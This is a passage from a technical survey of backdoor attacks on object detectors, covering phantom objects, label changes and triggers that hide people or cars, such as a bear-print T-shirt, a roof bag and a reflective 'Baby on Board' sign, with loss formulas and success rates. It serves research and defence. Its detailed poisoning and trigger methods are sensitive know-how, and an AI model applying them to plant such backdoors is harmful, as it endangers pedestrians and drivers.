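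Even so, the attack worked on only about half of the images for YOLOv3, compared with 89% to 99% for Faster R-CNN and DETR. Chan and colleagues reached 98% on YOLOv3 with the chessboard, so it is not resistant to phantoms in general. NMS may delete some phantoms because they overlap real objects, but Faster R-CNN also uses NMS, so this can't fully explain the gap. Lu and colleagues point to structural differences but don't specify them.

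Liu and colleagues attacked DETR in 2026 with cut-out photographs of a mug, pasted at many positions and sizes. Their attack success rate averaged 99.6% over positions across the whole image. A patch that always sat in one corner during training worked every time in that corner, but only 27.4% of the time on average over all positions. They counted an image as a success if the detector reported any box of the chosen class that did not sufficiently overlap a real object. The box did not have to be near the mug, so an ordinary false alarm of that class would also count.

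| Study | Trigger | Detectors | Generation ASR | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Small chessboard, half strength | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 | 95.4–98.3% | A "person" box on the trigger |
| Cheng and colleagues | Patch of coloured noise | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, YOLOv8, DETR | 91.9–99.1% | A "hair dryer" box around the trigger |
| Shin | Nearly invisible change to a rectangle | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 | 87.1–95.2% | A "person" box that fits the rectangle |
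| Lu and colleagues | Faint tile over the whole image | Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3, DETR | 49.0–99.3% | At least one extra box |
| Liu and colleagues | Photograph of a mug | DETR | 99.6% | A false "person" box anywhere |

### How much of this involves a camera

None of the success rates in the table was measured by photographing a scene with a physical trigger in it. Chan and colleagues write that their attacks can carry over to the physical world, but they tested them with chessboards blended into image files. Liu and colleagues photographed a real mug from several sides, then pasted the pictures into COCO images.

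The faint triggers could hardly be reproduced in a physical scene. Shin's pattern depends on the image it is added to, and nobody can shift the brightness of an entire street by a few steps in a repeating tile. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, gives this as the reason most detector backdoors use patches, which can be put on a real object, whereas a pattern over the whole image would require changing the whole scene.

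*Detector Collapse* provides the closest physical evidence. Its backdoors either flood the output with false boxes or blind the detector. Printed patterns worked in 27% to 52% of frames on average, depending on the pattern and on whether the angle or the distance varied, and a real basketball worked in about 75% of frames. These figures measure disruption of a whole scene, and it is unknown whether a single phantom person would appear more or less often.

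*Detector Collapse* also re-tested the 2022 generation attack, but only with digital triggers. On triggered COCO images, mAP was 17.0 for the backdoored Faster R-CNN and 33.2 for a clean one. The drop is surprisingly large, because phantoms of one class can lower only that class's AP, which reduces an average over 80 classes by at most 1.25 points. The remaining loss must have another cause, such as phantoms of many classes or real objects that the detector no longer finds.

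A printed version of the 2022 trigger would grow in the image as the car approached. If a person 1.7 metres tall fills the 60-pixel box, a 9-pixel trigger corresponds to a sign about 25 centimetres wide. When the car has covered half the distance to the sign, the sign is 18 pixels wide in the image, a size that never occurred in training.

### Braking for nobody

Chan and colleagues warn that a phantom pedestrian on a motorway could make a self-driving car brake and cause an accident. Cheng and colleagues add that emergency braking and swerving at high speed could roll the car over, and Shin mentions rear-end collisions. These scenarios are plausible, but none of the three studies tested one with a vehicle. If a security camera alerts a guard whenever it detects a person, the same attack would produce false alarms, and a guard who gets enough of them may stop checking.

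Tracking would filter out unreliable phantoms. Suppose a car brakes only after the detector reports a person in five consecutive frames. If the trigger works in 95% of frames, and each frame is independent, it has a 77% chance of working five times in a row. If it works in 35% of frames, roughly the rate for the printed patterns in *Detector Collapse* across different distances, the chance is 0.5%. Real frames are not independent, because a trigger that works at one angle and distance will probably work in the next frame too, so a printed trigger would do better than this at favourable moments.

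A phantom that appears reliably is harder to filter out, because a tracker receives similar detections from a stationary sign and a person standing still. Its size could reveal that it is fake. A real pedestrian gets larger in the image as the car approaches, but a detector trained only on phantoms of 30 by 60 pixels may keep reporting that size.

Radar and lidar, which measure the distance to solid surfaces, would detect nothing above a pattern painted on the road, but they would detect an upright board carrying the trigger and so partly confirm the phantom. Whether the car brakes for the phantom also depends on how it handles disagreement between its sensors. A car that brakes when either the camera or the lidar reports a pedestrian is less likely to hit a real one, but it will also brake for the phantom.

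## Changing an object's label, one object or the whole scene

A relabelling attack leaves the detector's boxes in place and changes their class labels. In regional misclassification, the trigger sits on an object and changes that object's label. For example, a sticker on a stop sign makes the detector label it a speed-limit sign. In global misclassification, one trigger somewhere in the image changes the label of every object. Re-tests in 2026 found that many relabelled objects had kept their true label alongside the false one, and that an attacker who controls training can largely prevent the true label from remaining. All the success rates below come from digital triggers.

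### Poisoning the labels

For the regional attack, Chan and colleagues blend a chessboard of 29 by 29 pixels into the top-left corner of every object that is not already a person. They change each of those objects' labels to "person" and leave the bounding-box coordinates unchanged. A photograph of a car and a stop sign therefore gets two triggers and two false labels. For the global attack, they blend a single chessboard of 49 by 49 pixels into the top-left corner of the image and again change every label to "person", so the poisoned annotations are identical in both attacks.

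A relabelling backdoor can accidentally become a generation backdoor. Shin fills an object's whole box with a faint pattern, so the pattern and the box have the same edges. The detector could then learn to draw a "person" box around any patch of the pattern, even one with no object inside. To prevent this, Shin spreads the pattern over the entire image 20% of the time and changes all the labels. In those images, the pattern doesn't show where the boxes belong, so the detector has to find the objects without it.

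Overlapping objects cause another problem. If a dog with a trigger stands in front of a car, part of the trigger also lies inside the car's box. The detector would have to learn that the same pattern changes the dog's label but not the car's. Shin avoids this conflict by poisoning the car too, then everything that overlaps the car, and so on until no overlapping box is left unpoisoned. When the attacker controlled the training process, this attack reached an ASR of 95.0% to 96.5% on VOC, depending on the detector. Shin did not check whether the detector still predicted the true labels as well.

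### The 2022 results

Chan and colleagues altered 30% of the training images for both attacks.

| Detector and dataset | Regional ASR | Global ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 88.2% | 61.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 62.8% | 47.4% |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 59.4% | 48.5% |

The rates are lower on COCO because it has many small objects, which the detector often misses with or without a trigger. The trigger's size may make this worse. A 29-pixel chessboard covers 82% of an object 32 pixels square, so even at half strength it obscures much of what the detector needs to draw a box.

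Chan and colleagues write that the global attack always scored below the regional one, but the two figures for YOLOv3 on VOC are identical, and one may be a misprint. Scored against the attacker's annotations, that detector had an mAP of 70.5 under the regional attack and 53.0 under the global one, so the global attack was probably weaker there too.

The choice of false label matters little. With "sheep" instead of "person", ASR for Faster R-CNN on VOC was 85.2% for the regional attack and 69.4% for the global one. This makes sense, because any object that is not a sheep can serve as a poisoned example. Retraining on clean images weakened both backdoors much more, cutting global ASR to about 14%. The remaining effect varied by class, with 38% of cars still labelled as people but only 5% of televisions.

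Later attempts have had mixed results. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military applications, tried BadDet on two vehicle detectors and reported success rates between 17.3% and 52%. The detectors also misclassified many clean images, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the trigger.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, planted stronger global backdoors in 72 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models, which had an mAP above 60 on clean images and below 5 on triggered ones. They had discarded weaker models, so the 72 do not show how often an attempt succeeds. The backdoors also made the attacker's class more common among the detector's raw predictions, even on clean images, and a defender can use this shift to detect them.

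### When the trigger is far from the object

A sticker on a stop sign lies inside the region the detector uses to classify the sign, while a global trigger usually lies outside it. Faster R-CNN classifies each proposal from the features cropped to it. Those features include some information from the surroundings, but a patch in the far corner of the image may have little or no influence on them. Chan and colleagues give this separation of trigger and object as the reason the global attack is harder.

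The repeating trigger of Lu and colleagues avoids the problem because every crop contains part of the pattern. They trained the detector to shift each label to the next class in the dataset's list. The ASR was 95.6% to 99.6% on VOC and 79.6% to 98.9% on COCO. Changing one chosen class into another without changing other labels was much harder, with rates from 31.4% to 83.0%. The same detector had to support every such pair of classes, of which COCO has more than 6,000. It also had to relabel only the chosen class, for example the chairs in a room but not the people sitting on them.

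Distance should matter less for DETR, because its attention layers relate every part of the image to every other part. But a global trigger can still depend on where it was during training. Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a patch always in the top-left corner. The patch worked on 85.2% of images when it was in that corner, but only 4.5% when averaged over positions across the whole image, the lowest average among the six attack goals they tested. In a related experiment on VOC, a corner patch worked up to about half the time when they moved it within an 80-pixel square around its training position.

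Training with pictures of a mug at many positions and sizes solved most of this. ASR was 84.7% in the corner and 82.6% across the image, although an image counted as a success if even one object was relabelled. Chan and colleagues had found a similar result on Faster R-CNN, where using random positions in both training and testing lowered global ASR only from 61.5% to 58.9%. For DETR at least, the trigger's distance from its training positions seems to matter more than its distance from the object.

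The patch's size also affects ASR. Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a 50-pixel patch, then resized the patch and kept it in the same corner. ASR was 87% at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels, the width the patch would appear to have from five times as far away.

Very faint triggers can make an attack look successful when it isn't. When Liu and colleagues added a pattern too faint for DETR to pick up, the attack seemed to work wherever they put the pattern, because the detector had learned to call many kinds of objects "person" with or without the trigger. On clean images, it gave the right label only 40% to 60% of the time, compared with more than 90% for a clean detector.

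### Two labels on one object

Dunnett and colleagues repeated the regional attack on COCO with three detectors, and ASR was above 99% on all of them. But the detectors also still reported many of the triggered objects under their original class. This share, the true detection rate (TDR), was 45% for Faster R-CNN, 58% for DINO and 76% for FCOS, so on FCOS the attack mostly added a second label instead of replacing the original.

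In 2022 the attack reached an ASR of 62.8% on COCO with Faster R-CNN, but small objects lowered that rate. Dunnett and colleagues leave out small objects, so their high ASR does not mean that the attack had improved.

The 2022 results also show signs of double labels. In the global attack on Faster R-CNN and VOC, 61.5% of objects received a "person" label. If all of them had lost their true label, the detector would have found at most 38.5% of objects under the right class. Average precision for a class cannot be much higher than the share of its objects that the detector finds, so mAP against the true annotations should have been 38.5 or less. It was actually 57.3, so roughly a fifth of the objects must have had both labels. The estimate is rough because mAP weights classes equally, whereas ASR weights objects equally.

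A detector can output both the true and the false label for one object because NMS usually runs separately for each class, so a "speed limit" box does not delete a "stop" box in the same place. During training, FCOS and Faster R-CNN match several overlapping predictions to each object, and a "stop" box remains if even one of them keeps the true class. Dunnett and colleagues argue that DINO and YOLOv5 concentrate the training error on one prediction per object, which makes the true label easier to suppress.

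Their results on traffic signs fit this explanation. With digital triggers in fixed positions, TDR was 86% for Faster R-CNN and 34% for FCOS, but only 6% for DINO and 3% for YOLOv5. On COCO, however, DINO kept more true labels than Faster R-CNN did, so the matching rule can't be the whole explanation.

Poisoning more of the training data does not reliably improve the attack. On traffic signs, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still returned double labels when Dunnett and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 100%. Poisoned data alone worked well on DINO and YOLOv5, but only at rates above 50%, which someone who contributes a small part of a public dataset can't expect to reach.

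The effect of a second label depends on how the car uses it. A car that stops for every reported stop sign would still stop, but one that keeps only the higher-scoring label might drive on. Neither ASR nor TDR measures which label scored higher.

### A penalty for recognising the true class

In their BadDet+ attack, Dunnett and colleagues add a training-loss term that directly targets the surviving true labels. The term applies to a prediction only if the IoU between its box and a triggered object's box exceeds a set threshold.

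For each such prediction, let z be the logit of the object's true class, meaning the raw number that the network outputs before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. The sigmoid function does the conversion:

σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The attacker picks a boundary τ and treats σ(z − τ) as the probability that the prediction still recognises the true class. It is one half when z equals τ. The attacker wants the opposite probability, 1 − σ(z − τ), to be close to 1. The usual way to push a probability towards 1 in training is to minimise its negative logarithm, which gives the penalty

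−log(1 − σ(z − τ))

Since 1 − σ(t) equals 1 / (1 + e^t), the penalty can also be written as log(1 + e^(z − τ)).

| z − τ | σ(z − τ) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4.02 |

A prediction that confidently recognises the stop sign adds about 220 times as much to the loss as one that has almost stopped recognising it. The middle column also gives the slope of the penalty, which is how hard training pushes z down. The push is close to its maximum of 1 for confident predictions and fades once z is well below τ. The penalty never grows faster than z, so it is more like a ramp than the wall Dunnett and colleagues compare it to.

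This version suits detectors that score each class independently, such as FCOS, DINO and YOLOv5. Faster R-CNN makes its classes compete for a total probability of 1, so the same logit can mean near certainty or an even split, depending on the other logits. For Faster R-CNN, the penalty therefore replaces z with

s = z_true − log Σ e^(z_c), summed over all classes c other than the true one

which is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true class. If the logits are 5 for "stop" and 0 for two alternatives, s is about 4.3 and "stop" has a probability of 99%. If one of the alternatives also has a logit of 5, s is about 0 and the probability drops to roughly 50%.

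The complete training loss is

L = L_det + λ · P

L_det is the ordinary detection loss on clean and poisoned images, P is the sum of the penalties, and λ sets their weight. An object without a trigger adds nothing to P, so P does not directly penalise the detector for recognising ordinary stop signs.

### Hiding an object as a change of label

The penalty lowers the true class's score, while the altered annotations determine, through the ordinary loss, what the detector learns to predict instead. Labelling the triggered stop sign "speed limit" raises the score for that class during training, while leaving the sign out of the annotations trains the detector to treat its region as background.

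Suppose a detector with an explicit background class assigns a stop sign 90% "stop", 5% "speed limit" and 5% background. Lowering the "stop" logit by 4 divides its weight by e⁴, or about 55, and leaves the other two weights unchanged. After rescaling to a total of 100%, "stop" has 14% and the alternatives have 43% each. A slight preference in the annotations then determines whether the driver-assistance system receives a speed-limit sign or nothing.

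Making an object disappear is therefore regional misclassification with "background" as the attacker's target class. The same penalty works for both goals, and the attacker only has to change the annotations.

### What the penalty achieves and costs

The table compares the regional attack on COCO with and without the penalty. The share of truly relabelled objects follows from ASR and TDR.

| Detector | Training | ASR | TDR | Truly relabelled | Clean mAP |
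|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | Poisoned data only | 99.5% | 75.9% | 24% | 36.1 |
| FCOS | With penalty | 99.3% | 2.8% | 96–97% | 38.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Poisoned data only | 99.5% | 44.7% | 55% | 35.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | With penalty | 99.5% | 3.2% | 96–97% | 36.2 |
| DINO | Poisoned data only | 99.3% | 58.3% | 41% | 46.1 |
| DINO | With penalty | 97.3% | 1.5% | 96–97% | 44.7 |

The attack on FCOS goes from relabelling a quarter of the objects to relabelling nearly all of them, but ASR barely changes, so an evaluation based on ASR alone would not have shown the improvement.

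With the penalty, FCOS and Faster R-CNN score about one point of mAP lower on clean images than they do without a backdoor. DINO scores 5.7 points lower, a larger drop than with poisoned data alone. A customer who knows what a clean DINO model should score might notice the difference.

YOLOv5 is an exception. On traffic signs with fixed trigger positions, adding the penalty lowered ASR from 96.6% with poisoned data alone to 92.0%, and raised TDR from 3.1% to 7.5%, even though Dunnett and colleagues had cut λ from 1 to 0.001 for this detector.

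They trace this to the loss functions. YOLOv5 uses binary cross-entropy, which for an absent class is the same as the penalty with τ = 0. Once the annotation says "speed limit", the ordinary loss already lowers the "stop" score, and adding the same term again may drive the outputs to extremes. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which shrinks the error of predictions that are already nearly right, and the penalty compensates for that reduction. In its most common setting, focal loss multiplies the error for an absent class by the square of that class's score, so a leftover "stop" score of 0.3 counts at only 9% of its normal weight.

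The trigger's colour made little difference. On traffic signs with randomly placed triggers, green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares worked at least as well as the blue square used in the main experiments. For FCOS, TDR was 17% with the blue square and 6% to 9% with the others.

The main limitation is that the attacker has to change the loss function and tell the training code which objects carry a trigger. A dishonest contractor or the publisher of a pretrained model can do this, but someone who only supplies poisoned images cannot. The extra computation adds at most about 12 minutes to each pass through COCO. Even with the penalty, all four detectors kept more of the true labels in photographs of real signs than in tests with digital triggers.

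## Making people and vehicles disappear

In 2022, Chan and colleagues used digital triggers to hide between 55% and 80% of people, and Ma and colleagues hid the wearer of an ordinary T-shirt in about 98% of video frames. Researchers have also hidden a real car from lidar by putting a bag on its roof, though a detector that combined lidar with a camera was harder to fool.

### Teaching a detector to overlook somebody

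To poison a training image, the attacker puts the trigger on a person and deletes the person's box. Her region now counts as background, so every candidate box that the detector places on her is a mistake. In a common form of the loss, a candidate with confidence p adds

−log(p) if the person has a box, and −log(1 − p) if not

If the detector already recognises people with a confidence of 0.95, a person labelled with a box adds about 0.05 to the loss, while a person without one adds 3.0, or 58 times as much. A few hundred poisoned images can therefore strongly influence training, even among thousands of clean ones.

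Linking the trigger to background reduces this error without making the network less confident about everybody else. But the link has to work for every candidate box on the person. Suppose ten candidates cover her and the trigger pushes each one below the confidence threshold 95% of the time. If the candidates are independent, all ten fall below it only 60% of the time. An attacker who wants to invent a person needs only one candidate to pass the threshold. With ten independent candidates and a 50% chance for each, at least one passes 99.9% of the time. Real candidates on one person share most of their pixels and tend to fall below the threshold together, so the actual difference in difficulty between hiding and inventing a person is smaller.

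Non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes hiding an object even harder. NMS deletes boxes that overlap a higher-scoring one, so if the trigger suppresses only the best box, the next-best box survives and the detector reports it instead. An attacker who controls training can penalise the surviving boxes directly, as Dunnett and colleagues do in BadDet+.

### Digital triggers on people

Chan and colleagues altered 20% of the training images. In each, they blended a half-strength 29-by-29-pixel chessboard into the top-left corner of every person's bounding box and deleted only those boxes from the annotations. The table shows the results on COCO and on the combined VOC 2007 and 2012 datasets. The right-hand column gives AP measured against the true annotations.

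| Detector and dataset | ASR | AP for "person", clean images | AP for "person", triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.3% | 76.6 | 27.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 80.0% | 56.8 | 11.2 |
| YOLOv3, VOC | 55.3% | 76.8 | 51.0 |
| YOLOv3, COCO | 57.4% | 75.3 | 32.1 |

With clean detectors, the same chessboard hid fewer than 5% of people.

When the attack succeeds, the detector's confidence usually falls far below the detection threshold. Hidden people had an average confidence below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger, and over 80% of them scored below 0.15. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would therefore recover fewer than one in five of them and cause more false alarms.

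Faster R-CNN missed more people on COCO than on VOC, which is a little surprising because COCO's many small objects made relabelling less successful. The chessboard has a fixed size, so it covers a larger share of a small person and may be easier to recognise there. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that larger triggers hid objects more reliably.

The lower rate for sheep, 37.2%, does not prove that a rare class is harder to hide, because that test used a poisoning rate of 1% instead of 20%. An attacker who can contribute new photographs of sheep could raise the poisoning rate.

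After Chan and colleagues retrained the poisoned COCO detectors on clean VOC images, the chessboard still hid 63.0% of people from Faster R-CNN and 50.9% from YOLOv3. This backdoor survived retraining much better than the relabelling ones did, probably because people look much the same in both datasets.

### A shop-bought shirt

Ma and colleagues first tried a hat as the trigger. They switched to a T-shirt because a guard may ask a visitor to take off a hat, but rarely a shirt. The online shop that sold the blue shirt with the cartoon bear also sold it in other colours.

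They filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors, wearing the blue shirt or the same design in black or yellow. They took 502 images from the footage and drew a box around everybody except the person in blue. The boxes around people in black and yellow shirts train the detector not to ignore somebody because of the bear design alone. They later added 50 images taken in poor light or from a long distance, and mixed the full set with about 14,000 ordinary images from VOC.

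They trained three one-stage detectors on this mixture: YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, which does not use anchors. To save time, they started from pretrained networks. The poisoned images alone were enough to plant the backdoor in all three. With Faster R-CNN, the attack mostly failed until they also changed the training procedure.

For testing, the team shot 19 short, single-take videos with an iPhone 11, totalling about 11,800 frames. They report that nobody who wore the trigger shirt in these videos appeared in the training images. An attack counted as successful in a frame if no box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the wearer. This rule favours the attacker because a person counts as hidden even if the detector finds them but draws a box around only the upper 45% of their body, which gives an IoU of 0.45.

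The preprint appeared in 2022 and an expanded version in 2025. Both report the same videos and main results, so the later version is not a replication. It adds tests with other blue shirts and releases the dataset.

### Results by scene

The table gives the average ASR for each scene. It leaves out one video in which the wearer walks away from the camera.

| Scene | Videos | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
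|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rooms | 3 | 1–2 m | 90.5% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | 1 | Up to 5 m | 98.1% | 100% | 91.4% |
| Camera moving around the wearer | 1 | Up to 1 m | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Open ground outdoors | 5 | Up to 7 m | 99.3% | 99.4% | 98.4% |
| Car park ramp, dark to bright | 3 | Up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Basketball court, more than 10 people | 3 | 1–10 m | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
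| Crowded canteen, poor light | 2 | Under 4 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without the canteen, the averages over 16 videos are 97.9% for YOLOv3, 98.6% for YOLOv4 and 99.0% for CenterNet.

Crowds made no visible difference. The detectors still missed only the wearer in a canteen where no one else knew about the experiment. Ma and colleagues point out that the wearer was close to the camera and within 10 degrees of facing it, which made this an easy test.

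Ma and colleagues consider distance and light the most important factors, because both affect how clearly the bear appears on camera. The best evidence is the effect of the 50 extra training images. Without them, YOLOv3's average was 85.9%. Adding them raised one basketball video from 58.2% to 100% and one car park video from 70.4% to 100%. But another basketball video, shot at the same place, had already reached 99.0% without them, so conditions that the scene descriptions do not capture must also matter.

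Distance should matter, as a rough calculation shows. If the camera's view is 12 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, and the software shrinks the picture to YOLO's input width of 416 pixels, a bear 25 centimetres wide is only about 9 pixels wide in the image. At that size the detector can distinguish a print on the shirt but can hardly identify it.

Viewing angle is a more likely cause of the weakest results than light. YOLOv3 did worst in the small rooms, at only one or two metres, and did perfectly on the darker ramp. In its worst video, at 82.9%, the wearer turns all the way around.

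The figures for angle, however, are hard to interpret. In that video and the one with the moving camera, the wearer's back is towards the camera for part of the time, hiding the bear. Ma and colleagues write that the detectors then find the wearer, as they should, yet CenterNet's ASR is 100% for both videos. They do not explain whether they left out the frames without a visible bear or the shirt also worked from behind.

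No test measures the effect of folds separately. The shirt creases as people walk, turn, sit down and stand up, yet the attack's success rate is high, so ordinary creases seldom stop it. A jacket that covers half of the bear might stop it, but no video tests this systematically.

### How specific the trigger is

The video of the wearer walking away is a useful control because it shows the same blue shirt on the same dim ramp, but without the bear in view. The detector missed the wearer in only 5 of 661 frames. Ma and colleagues report no results for a clean detector on their footage, so this is the best available evidence that the scenes themselves did not prevent detection.

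Other colours of the shirt did not activate the backdoor. Five students stood side by side, each in a different colour of the shirt, and took turns wearing the blue one. CenterNet missed whoever had it on and found the others, including those in two colours that were not in the training images. CenterNet also missed a student who wore the blue shirt back to front, as long as the bear was visible.

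As a harder test, Ma and colleagues bought three blue shirts with other pictures and filmed a short video with each. The detector missed the wearers in 0.4%, 14.5% and 0% of frames. The training images included the bear on shirts of other colours but no blue shirts with other pictures, so training did little to make the detector respond to the bear specifically. The team expects that adding such shirts to the training images, with correct boxes, would prevent these accidental disappearances.

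The backdoor has little effect on accuracy on clean images. YOLOv3's mAP was 86.2 without the backdoor and 86.1 with it, YOLOv4's rose from 85.2 to 86.3, and CenterNet's stayed at 76.5. AP for "person", the class under attack, changed by less than one point in each detector.

### Compared with printed patches

The 2022 preprint breaks its comparison with adversarial patterns down by method and setting.

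| Method | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch on cardboard | YOLOv2 | 19% | 17% |
| Pattern printed on a T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 64% | 47% |
| Another printed pattern | YOLOv2 | Not given | 50% |
| Backdoor with the bear T-shirt | YOLOv3 | 90.5% | 99.3% |
| Backdoor with the bear T-shirt | YOLOv4 | 94.7% | 99.4% |

The test sets differ, and Ma and colleagues think their own scenes were harder. If so, the table understates the backdoor's advantage, but nobody has tested all of these methods on the same footage. The expanded version omits the table.

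A large gap is still plausible, because an adversarial pattern has to exploit weaknesses the finished detector already has, and a crease or a change of angle can make it fail. The backdoored detector has learned to recognise the shirt from hundreds of images with creases and different angles.

### Retraining removes the backdoor at a distance first

When Ma and colleagues retrained the backdoored CenterNet to recognise two more classes, average ASR over the 16 videos fell from 99.0% to 78.5%. In the four videos shot within two metres, where the bear on the shirt was large and clear, the shirt still worked in every frame. In the other twelve, where the bear was small or blurred, average ASR was about 71%. The worst result came from a video shot on open ground, where ASR fell from 97.1% to 52.6%.

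Retraining would hardly have changed the backdoor for a camera at a door. With a camera overlooking a yard, though, the detector would now pick up the wearer in many frames, and a guard would probably notice. Ma and colleagues expect longer retraining to weaken the backdoor further, but they tested only one training schedule.

### How far the T-shirt results reach

The training images show three volunteers, and the test videos also have few wearers. The same person wears the blue shirt in at least the three videos in small rooms. The swapping test suggests that the wearer's identity matters little, but it used only CenterNet and has no reported success rate.

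The full set of tests also used only one trigger garment, a saturated blue shirt with a large cartoon bear. That shirt is easy to recognise, and a plain grey shirt or a small company logo could give very different results. This limits what the tests show about the scenario Ma and colleagues find most alarming, in which an attacker uses a company's uniform as the trigger and a self-driving car fails to see the company's employees. Many uniforms look much more like other clothing than the bear shirt does.

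The training and test conditions may overlap more than the use of different wearers suggests. The same team filmed both sets and does not say whether it filmed them in different places. It also used the same videos to measure the benefit of the 50 extra images and to produce the final results. If the team chose those images after seeing where the attack failed, 98% is too high an estimate for a new location, and the earlier average of 85.9% may be closer.

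Finally, the tests only cover distances up to 10 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels that far in 0.7 seconds, so its detector has to find a pedestrian much earlier. If the bear on the shirt is too small to recognise at 30 metres, the car may detect the wearer and start braking before the shirt has any effect. The results therefore apply more to surveillance cameras than to traffic.

### A bag on the roof of a car

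Ma and colleagues suggest that a number plate could hide a car from other cars in the same way, but they did not test this. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues hid a real car from a detector that uses lidar instead of a camera (*Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, 2022). The sensor's laser pulses produce a cloud of points in space, and the detector draws three-dimensional boxes in that cloud.

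An attacker cannot easily repaint points that come from a solid car, but can add points by placing an object on it. Zhang and colleagues chose the roof, where the sensor has a clear view. To find the best spot, they trained their own copy of the detector and solved

max over τ_c of Σ D(f(x), f(x − v + v′)), with d(τ_c, v_c) < ε

Here x is a lidar scan, v is the set of points on the car, and v′ is the same car with the trigger on it. The function f extracts the detector's learned features, and D measures how much they change. The condition keeps the trigger's centre τ_c close to the car's centre v_c. Within that limit, the trigger goes where it changes the features most.

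They then added the trigger to cars in the training scans and deleted those cars' boxes. In simulation, with 14% of the scans poisoned, a ball with a radius of 0.4 metres hid 92% of cars from a detector called PIXOR, 83% from PointPillars and 63% from VoxelNet. When the ball was placed at random spots on the roof, it hid 74% of cars from PIXOR.

For the physical test, they put a lidar sensor on one car and drove it towards a black Honda sedan, from 30 metres away to 5. They trained PIXOR with either a cargo bag or an exercise ball as the trigger.

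| Object on the roof | Lidar frames | Car hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96% |
| Cargo bag, 10 cm to one side | 427 | 92% |
| Cargo bag, sedan moving | 256 | 95% |
| Cardboard box in place of the bag | 194 | 76% |
| Suitcase in place of the bag | 191 | 76% |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97% |
| Exercise ball, up to 30 cm away | 152 | 90% |
| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92% |

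Without a trigger, the backdoored detector found fewer cars than a clean one, but the difference was under 10 percentage points.

The physical rates are slightly higher than the simulated one, probably because the physical tests used a single sedan at close range, while the simulation covered all the cars in ordinary street scenes.

Zhang and colleagues present the results for the box and the suitcase as a strength, because the attacker does not need the exact object. They are also a serious weakness, because many people carry luggage on the roof. If a suitcase can replace the cargo bag, this detector may miss those people's vehicles too, and a company that tests its cars on public roads would probably notice.

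The missing boxes could also reveal the attack, since a car is easy to recognise in a scan. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues left the real cars unchanged and put the trigger on added clusters of points that resemble a car to the detector but not to a person. Fifty volunteers recognised the fake cars in only 13.5% of their answers. This version hid the real sedan in 94% of frames with the bag and 89% with the ball.

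### A sign in the rear window

A car with a camera as well as lidar might still detect the sedan under the bag, and Zhang and colleagues name this as a possible defence. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *MOBA* with a much less conspicuous trigger. They coated a metal plate of about 20 by 30 centimetres with titanium dioxide paint, disguised it as a "Baby on Board" sign and fixed it to a car's rear window. The materials cost less than $10.

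The window returns few laser pulses, so a bright plate stands out there. Polished metal reflects strongly, but mostly in one direction, and the pulse returns to the sensor only if the angle is right. A rough white surface scatters light in all directions. To choose a material, Chaturvedi and colleagues computed a score

0.2 × mirror-like reflection + 0.8 × scattered reflection

averaged over many angles. Titanium dioxide scored 0.26, aluminium 0.21, copper 0.20 and paper 0.17. The score picked the best material but ranked the others poorly. In physical tests of a related attack, which makes the detector draw a car's box too small, titanium dioxide succeeded 96% of the time, copper 78%, paper 46% to 51%, and aluminium only 37%.

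*Mirage* (2026) uses a disappearance trigger made of 30 mirror-finish chrome reflectors on a thin frame about 40 centimetres across. The poisoned training scans keep their correct labels. The paper shows the device as a rendering. Reflections from mirror-like surfaces depend heavily on angle, so tests on a moving car would be especially informative. The poisoning lowered accuracy on clean scans in every setting the paper compares.

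Chaturvedi and colleagues trained their detectors on KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes, with 15% of the scans poisoned. They added a simulated plate to the lidar scans and did not alter the camera images. The number of simulated points across the plate shrinks in proportion to distance, as it would in a real scan. For the test, they recorded about 500 pairs of camera images and lidar scans with the real plate on a car.

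The headline success rate of 93.5% is for shrinking boxes, not for hiding cars. A shrunken box can cause an accident, but the driving system still detects that something is there. When the attack aimed to make cars disappear, the plate hid 95.3% of them from VoxelNet, which uses lidar alone, and 58.3% from MVX-Net, which adds camera input to VoxelNet.

The camera therefore seems to help, plausibly because MVX-Net had to learn to ignore a car plainly visible in the picture, which contained no trigger during training. But the protection is partial, and it did not extend to the shrinking attack, which succeeded 95.9% of the time on MVX-Net.

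MVX-Net's mAP on triggered samples fell by 99.8%, although about 42% of the boxes remained. Those boxes may have been in the wrong place, been the wrong size or had low scores.

The rates are also less precise than 500 samples would allow. Many of the shrinking attack's rates match a whole number out of 49 (95.9% is 47 of 49, 81.6% is 40 and 79.6% is 39), so these tests probably used about 49 samples each. If the disappearance test on MVX-Net was equally small, chance alone could move its 58% by about 14 points either way.

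An attacker could also target the camera half of such a system. *BadFusion* (2024) puts triggers into the camera images to shrink or hide objects in the combined output. When Chaturvedi and colleagues repeated this attack with their own sign, it shrank boxes 63% of the time. They also added a lidar trigger to the training data, so their result does not show how well a trigger visible only to the camera would work on a real car.

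## Hiding any object and disabling the whole detector

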